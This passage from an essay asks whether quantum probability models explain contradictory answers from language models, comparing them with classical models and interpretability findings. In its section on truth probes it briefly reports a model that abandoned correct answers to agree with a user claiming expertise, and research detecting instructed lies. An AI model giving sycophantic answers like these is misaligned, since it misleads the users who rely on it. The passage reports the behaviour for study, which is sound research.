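In the plane version of the quantum model, each question needs only the angle between its "yes" line and the state, so n questions take n parameters. A quantum model in four dimensions, with a two-dimensional subspace for each answer, needs four numbers for each question and three for the state. Rotating the state and all the subspaces together doesn't change any probability, and six numbers specify such a rotation, so the total is 4n + 3 − 6 = 4n − 3.

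| Model | Parameters | 2 questions | 5 questions | 10 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free table | n(2n − 1) | 6 | 45 | 190 |
| Repetition, one rate per pair | n(n + 1)/2 | 3 | 15 | 55 |
| Quantum, four dimensions | 4n − 3 | 5 | 17 | 37 |
| Repetition, one rate for all | n + 1 | 3 | 6 | 11 |
| Quantum, plane | n | 2 | 5 | 10 |

Pothos and Busemeyer's reply therefore succeeds against the free table. With ten questions, the plane model derives 190 probabilities from ten angles, which is much more than relabelling. An eleventh question adds 41 numbers to the free table but only one angle to the plane model. The new question's first-position probability determines this angle except for its sign, and the model then predicts the other 40 numbers. But the repetition model with one rate predicts the same 40 numbers from the same measurement, so a small classical model has this advantage too.

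The plane model has few parameters, but this restricts what it can predict. If a language model is evenly split on a question, the "yes" line must be 45 degrees from the state, on one side or the other. Two such questions must therefore have either the same line or perpendicular lines. The second answer would then always repeat the first or always be the opposite of it, even if one question were about bridges and the other about cats. Allowing complex numbers in the vectors removes this implausible prediction but raises the number of parameters to 2n − 1. The repetition model with one rate is also very restrictive, and order effects in human surveys do not generally fit it.

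### Comparisons in human data

Counting parameters is only a rough measure of flexibility, because some parameters may let a model fit many more patterns than others do. A better measure is the Bayes factor, the ratio of the probabilities that two models assign to the observed data, each averaged over the parameter values its model allows. A model that could have fitted almost any result does badly, because it spreads its probability over many results that did not occur.

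Pothos and Busemeyer describe one such comparison, which used people's choices between gambles. It compared a quantum model with a traditional model that had the same number of parameters and was based on prospect theory, an account of how people weigh gains and losses. The average Bayes factor favoured the quantum model by 2.07 or 2.47, depending on the assumed distribution of parameter values. This advantage is modest, and it is little evidence of how the quantum model would do against a classical model designed for context effects. In 2013 they knew of no other comparison of this kind. They also report a study of medical judgements that changed with the order of the evidence, which a quantum model fitted better than a rival with the same number of parameters.

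Other comparisons are less favourable to quantum models. *Markov versus quantum dynamic models of belief change during evidence monitoring* (2019) compares models on people's choices and decision times. A classical Markov model did slightly better than a quantum model of an isolated system. A quantum model of a system that interacts with its surroundings did slightly better than the Markov model, but models of this type gradually become classical Markov models. The paper suggests combining the two approaches. *An evidential Markov decision making model* (2017) adds an uncertain state to a classical Markov model, and reports that this model predicts the disjunction effect with fewer free parameters than a quantum model.

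The best result for quantum models is probably the quantum sequential sampler's success in modelling people's election judgements. But for order effects, classical repetition models did about as well as the quantum model. The human evidence therefore gives no general reason to prefer either kind of model for a new respondent such as a chatbot.

### A test that both sides could fail

Without restrictions, classical and quantum models can both fit any answers to two questions asked in both orders, so comparing the two frameworks as wholes is pointless. Bradley Love, another commentator on Pothos and Busemeyer's article, expected faster progress from testing specific models.

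For a fair test, each side should commit to a model before seeing the data. The quantum modeller would have to specify the number of dimensions, the size of the subspaces and any rule about which question comes first. The classical modeller would have to specify which features of the prompt matter and how they affect the answers. Both would fit their parameters to some question pairs and predict the answers to the rest, including pairs whose second question never came second in the fitting data. The better model is the one that assigns the higher probability to the new answers. Anyone who changes a model after it fails should test it again on fresh data.

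The choice of models to compare against matters as much as the scoring. Outperforming a joint distribution that ignores context is weak evidence for a quantum model. A quantum model of order effects should at least outperform the repetition model, and one of wording effects should outperform Huang's two-parameter equations. Similarly, matching a table is no evidence for a classical model that merely copies it.

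No study of language models appears to have met this standard. Kang's test comes closest on the quantum side, because the QQ equality could fail and often did. But Kang did not fit competing models to some of the answers and then use them to predict the rest. Smolin and Wilder did make such predictions, using their classical model with one belief and several thresholds. They did not test a quantum model, so their success does not show that one would have done worse. Of the two approaches, though, only the classical one has so far successfully predicted new answers from language models.

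## Does anything inside a language model resemble the formalism?

Internally, language models resemble quantum models of judgement only loosely. Both represent information as vectors, but they turn vectors into probabilities by different rules, and a language model keeps its earlier answers, whereas a quantum model overwrites its state. Experiments on the internals of language models link conflicting answers to more ordinary causes, such as a passage that overrides stored knowledge or a character the model has adopted. Some researchers have built networks on quantum rules, but have tested how fast they learn, not whether they give contradictory answers.

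### From scores to probabilities

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token of the prompt by a long list of numbers, its activation vector, and revises these vectors in a series of layers. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and feed-forward blocks then transform each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector h by a vector w for each word in its vocabulary, which gives every word a score. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

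P(word k) = exp(wₖ · h) / (the sum of exp(wⱼ · h) over all words j).

The quantum rule squares the scores instead. In the bridge example, with the state at 60 degrees, the scores for "yes" and "no" to A are cos 60° = 0.50 and sin 60° = 0.87. The table shows the probability of a "yes" under each rule.

| State vector | Squared projection | Softmax |
|---|---|---|
| At 60 degrees | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Pointing the opposite way | 0.25 | 0.59 |
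| Twice as long | 0.25, after rescaling to length 1 | 0.32 |

Flipping the vector's sign leaves the two probabilities unchanged under the quantum rule but swaps them under softmax. Lengthening the vector moves the softmax probabilities further apart, whereas a quantum state always has length 1. Squaring the components can also give an answer a probability of exactly zero, which softmax never does.

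With two possible answers, softmax reduces to σ(score for "yes" − score for "no"), where σ is the logistic function in Huang's equations. This shared form is weak evidence about the mechanism, because any two probabilities can be written this way. Similarly, anyone can rewrite a softmax output as squared projections by using the square roots of the probabilities as coordinates. Doing so doesn't help predict the next answer, which depends on how the state changes between questions.

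### What happens to an earlier answer

Engineers also call a transformer's multiplications by learned matrices "projections". Applying a quantum projector twice gives the same result as applying it once, but ordinary training doesn't require this of a learned matrix. Quantum states change linearly between measurements, whereas feed-forward blocks and the softmax inside each attention head are nonlinear.

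The plane model and a transformer also treat earlier answers differently. In the plane model, a "yes" to A moves the state onto A's line and erases everything else about the earlier state. A transformer stores vectors for all the earlier tokens, and in a standard chat model these vectors stay the same as the conversation continues. The transformer can therefore use the description of the bridge, its first answer and its second answer separately. Nebli, Saadatdoorabi and Yam (2026), in *Deep Sequence Modeling with Quantum Dynamics*, calculate that a small 12-layer transformer stores about 120 million numbers for a text of 10,000 tokens.

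Picking a token resembles a quantum measurement in one way, since one outcome is selected at random and later calculations depend on it. *Bayes or Heisenberg* (Tresp, Li and colleagues, 2025) extends the comparison to attention. In the Tensor Brain, their model of perception and memory, a measurement picks one concept at random and adds its vector to the state. Attention adds the average of all the concept vectors, weighted by their probabilities, as if a measurement had taken place but its result were unknown. To get from quantum theory to this network, however, Tresp and colleagues replace the quantum state with a probabilistic one. That removes the phases, and without them there is no interference to explain the conjunction fallacy.

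### Two meanings of "superposition"

A feature is a property that a language model represents internally, such as whether a text is in French. Researchers who study these features often say they are "in superposition", meaning that a model represents more features in its activation vectors than the vectors have dimensions.

For example, a plane has room for only two perpendicular directions, but it can represent three features as directions 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the reading along its own direction is 1 and the reading along each of the others is cos 120° = −0.5. A nonlinear step that replaces negative numbers with zero removes these false readings. If the first two features are both active with strength 1, the reading for each is only 0.5, so this arrangement works best when few features are active at once.

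A quantum superposition combines mutually exclusive answers to one question, such as "safe" and "not safe". The answers are perpendicular vectors, so there can't be more of them than there are dimensions. Packed features can occur together, since a text can be both French and about bridges. Overlap between packed features is also called interference, but it is an error that the network has to suppress, whereas quantum interference is part of how the probabilities are calculated. Packed features are therefore no evidence of quantum superposition.

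### Directions for truth and impossibility

Probes can often separate true from false statements along a single direction in a model's activations, with true statements towards one end and false ones towards the other. In quantum logic, by contrast, a proposition and its negation are at right angles, and the two ends of a line count as the same proposition.

Language models also represent truth along more than one direction. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) recounts that Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler found a two-dimensional subspace in which a second direction tracks whether a statement is affirmative or negated. Probes trained only on affirmative statements therefore fail on negated ones, as Herrmann and Levinstein had found. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* also finds that, in the small models it examines, a single direction captures less of the available signal when the model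 has learned fewer of the facts.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B using five kinds of truth, including empirical, logical and ethical truth. A probe trained on one kind usually worked on the others, but it did little better than chance on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandoned its original answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. A probe trained on all the data did detect these lies, so the activations contain a signal that distinguishes answers the model switched to agree with the user from answers it kept.

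The angle between two probes' directions, adjusted for how much the activations vary in each dimension, predicted almost perfectly how well one probe would work on the other's data (R² = 0.98). This looks like the angle between two questions in a quantum model, but it predicts how well a probe will work, not how the language model will answer one question after another.

These probe results are correlations. Researchers test for causes by steering, which means adding a vector to the model's activations while it runs. When Ying and colleagues steered along directions specific to one kind of truth, the model became more confident in correct answers relative to incorrect ones. Steering along the general direction made performance slightly worse. So a direction that researchers can use to detect truth is not necessarily one that the model uses to answer.

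An exploratory experiment from August 2026 found that falsehood and impossibility have different directions in the activations of Google's Gemma 3 4B. It used 15 topics, each written as a truth, an ordinary falsehood, an improbable claim, a nonsensical sentence and a necessary falsehood. When asked to label the sentences, the model called 12 of the 15 ordinary falsehoods contradictions. But a probe for impossibility, applied to the model's activations, perfectly separated the necessary falsehoods from the ordinary ones. The probe's direction was nearly perpendicular to the truth direction.

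Quantum logic represents every contradiction by the zero subspace, which has no direction, so nothing in the formalism corresponds to the impossibility direction. Perpendicular lines in quantum logic represent propositions that exclude each other, whereas the near-right angle in Gemma suggests that truth and impossibility are largely separate properties. The experiment does not support the idea that the model believes contradictions, because the probe only classified sentences. The experiment was also correlational and used one small model.

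### Stored knowledge, the prompt and competing rules

*Memory vs. Context?* (2026) lists three kinds of knowledge conflict. The prompt can contradict what the model learned in training, two parts of the prompt can contradict each other, or the stored knowledge can be inconsistent, so that rephrasing a question can change the answer. The last kind is closest to the bridge example, but researchers have studied it least. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026), which tries to locate such conflicts inside models, counts only two notable earlier studies.

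Conflicts between the prompt and stored knowledge have received far more attention. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites tests of six models on questions they could answer correctly without added context. When an irrelevant passage preceded the question, the models disregarded the answer they had learned in over 60% of cases. In the paper's own tests, four of five models followed a passage at least 94% of the time, whether their certainty was low or high. These results describe behaviour and do not identify a mechanism.

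There is causal evidence too. According to *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026), Minder and colleagues trained models to choose between the prompt and their prior knowledge, then found that adjusting a single direction in one layer changes how much the model relies on the prompt. This is a classical mechanism with one adjustable number, though the extra training may have made it simpler than in an ordinary chat model.

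In *Memory vs. Context?*, Li and colleagues found that some attention heads pushed the answer towards the prompt and others towards memory, but heads could switch roles when the degree of conflict changed slightly. Changing a single head therefore didn't reliably steer the answer, and the effects of changing several heads were not always additive.

Softmax alone can make the combined effect of two changes differ from the sum of their separate effects, which may look like quantum interference. Suppose the score for "yes" is 4 below the score for "no", so "yes" has a probability of 0.02, and two changes each raise the "yes" score by 2. Either change alone raises the probability to 0.12, an increase of about 10 percentage points, but both together raise it to 0.50, an increase of 48.

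Several rules of thumb can also contribute to one answer. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) examines prompts whose worked examples disagree. It cites earlier studies that identified attention heads that promote wrong answers after misleading examples, and other components that contribute to a preference for certain positions. In an invented example, knowledge of the bridge adds 2 to the score difference in favour of "yes", a misleading example subtracts 1.5, and a preference for the last option, "no", subtracts 1. The total is −0.5, so "yes" has a probability of 0.38. Printing "yes" last would reverse the answer without changing the model's knowledge of the bridge, because the preference would then add 1, giving a total of 1.5 and a probability of 0.82.

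Researchers can test an account like this by disabling one influence at a time. *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (2026) uses such methods on conflicts between stored knowledge and the prompt. It switches off feed-forward blocks, or stops the tokens that name a person or company from attending to the retrieved passage, and measures how the model's preference between the two answers changes. If the influences are additive, removing the position effect from the invented case should raise the probability of "yes" to 0.62 in both versions. Li and colleagues' results suggest that real models will often deviate from simple addition.

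### Answers that belong to a character

A model may also contradict itself because it is playing different characters. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied this mainly in Google's Gemma 3 27B. They gave the model yes-no questions with each possible answer filled in, and trained a probe to tell factual answers from false ones. Telling the model to give opposite answers because it was "opposite day" was enough to reverse the probe's classifications. They therefore trained a second probe on both normal and opposite-day prompts, so that it would track facts and not just the expected reply.

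Even the second probe reversed during some conversations. By the end of one in which the model discussed its own consciousness, the probe classified the answer that it has subjective experiences as factual and the denial as non-factual. Answers about basic science stayed roughly where they had been. Replaying a script from another model had a similar effect, so the model didn't need to have written its side of the conversation. The effect was much weaker when the prompt clearly presented similar material as a science fiction story. In a scripted debate between two models about whether they were conscious, the representation shifted back and forth.

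Lampinen and colleagues think the model may be playing a role that the conversation suggests. The weak effect of the story fits this explanation, because reading about a character is different from speaking as one. The probe results are correlational, but the researchers also steered the model and found that the same intervention had very different effects at different points in a conversation. This is causal evidence that the direction's influence depends on context, but it does not establish that role-playing is the cause.

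Squared projections could in principle produce such differences. Ignoring rescaling, adding 0.2 to a projection of 0.5 raises its square from 0.25 to 0.49, while adding 0.2 to a projection of −0.5 lowers it to 0.09. But many other nonlinear steps in a transformer could do the same, so the steering results are not evidence for squaring in particular.

Instructions to lie also show up in a model's activations. *Representations in Motion* (2026) tracked these activations through the layers as a model responded to the same statements under instructions to be honest and to lie. The paths began to diverge at around the ninth layer, and a classifier could use them to distinguish honest answers, successful lies and failed attempts to lie with 90% accuracy, against 33% by chance. This is also a correlation. If further interventions confirm that characters control the answers, the characters could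 serve as the fragments in a theory of fragmented belief, with cues in the conversation determining which one is active.

### Networks built on quantum rules

In February 2026, Nebli, Saadatdoorabi and Yam proposed a sequence model that runs on ordinary computers and is designed to use the formalism as its mechanism. Its state is a vector of complex numbers, each with a magnitude and a phase, and the vector's length is always 1. Each incoming token rotates the state, and squared projections of the state give the probabilities of the next token. After "The bank was", the state would contain both the financial and the river meaning. If the next word is "steep", the rotation should cancel the contributions of the financial meaning.

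The paper considers tasks in which the right output depends on the relation between two tokens. It proves that a quantum-rule model with N complex dimensions can solve them exactly, whereas a comparable real-valued model with a softmax output needs at least N² − 2 dimensions, or 1,022 when N = 32. The proof covers a simplified network in which each token always causes the same rotation, and it assumes that the table of target log-probabilities has full rank. The advantage comes largely from the squaring, so a real-valued model that squared its scores could close much of the gap. The paper reports no experiments on language.

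This network also lacks one of the four rules of the standard quantum model of judgement, which is that the state is projected onto each answer after it is given. Instead, each token the network produces determines the next rotation, which preserves the state's length. The proof of the QQ equality depends on the projection, so even a language model that uses the quantum probability rule for every word need not satisfy the equality.

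In August 2026, Nebli, Keibel and colleagues trained a more practical version in *The Quantum Shortcut*. They compared two networks of 253 million parameters with conventional ones of the same size on three collections of text. Both used complex numbers but kept an ordinary softmax for their output. One was based on the transformer and squared projections inside its attention heads. The other was based on Mamba, an architecture that carries a running summary of the text, and did not use squared projections.

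The Mamba and transformer versions both learned faster than the ordinary models at first. On a collection of web pages, the Mamba version needed 197 training steps to reach an accuracy that ordinary Mamba reached after 581. The transformer version needed 219 steps and the ordinary transformer 484. But the transformer version's lead shrank as training continued, and on the smallest collection the ordinary transformer finished ahead. The researchers ran each comparison only once. The Mamba version's gain was larger and lasted longer, but that version doesn't use squared projections, so its gain is not evidence for the quantum probability rule. The experiments also didn't test order effects or contradictory answers.

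### What a match would add

A defender of quantum models can rightly reply that none of this matters, because a model of behaviour need not describe the mechanism. Tresp and colleagues make the same point about quantum models of human judgement. The softmax inside a transformer doesn't refute a quantum model of its answers, and a good fit wouldn't show that the transformer squares projections. Classical models don't have to describe the mechanism either, so the repetition model can predict answers without specifying how repetition happens.

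Two models that predict the same answers may still predict different results when someone alters the inside of the network. One that also matched the mechanism would predict those results correctly. In the bridge example, suppose a researcher could find the state at 60 degrees and reverse its component along A's "yes" line, which would move the state to 120 degrees. The probability of a "yes" to A would stay at 0.25, but the probability of a "yes" to B would fall from 0.75 to zero, because 120 degrees is the direction of not-B. It would be remarkable if an intervention on a real language model had this effect.

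Researchers already have the tools to test the repetition model with a different intervention. If the second answer copies the first through attention, blocking attention to the first answer should remove the order effect, unless another token already carries the same information.

Existing results on truth directions do not seem to fit the quantum formalism. In earlier experiments, researchers made a model treat false statements as true, and true ones as false, by shifting its activations along such a direction. The sign of the projection therefore matters, but the quantum formalism squares the projection, which would discard the sign. A quantum modeller could reply that the relevant state is some other vector, or a more complicated function of the activations. This is a fair reply if the modeller specifies the state and the subspaces before the intervention. If they can be chosen afterwards,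 the quantum account can fit the result of any intervention, just as a free phase can fit almost any answer.
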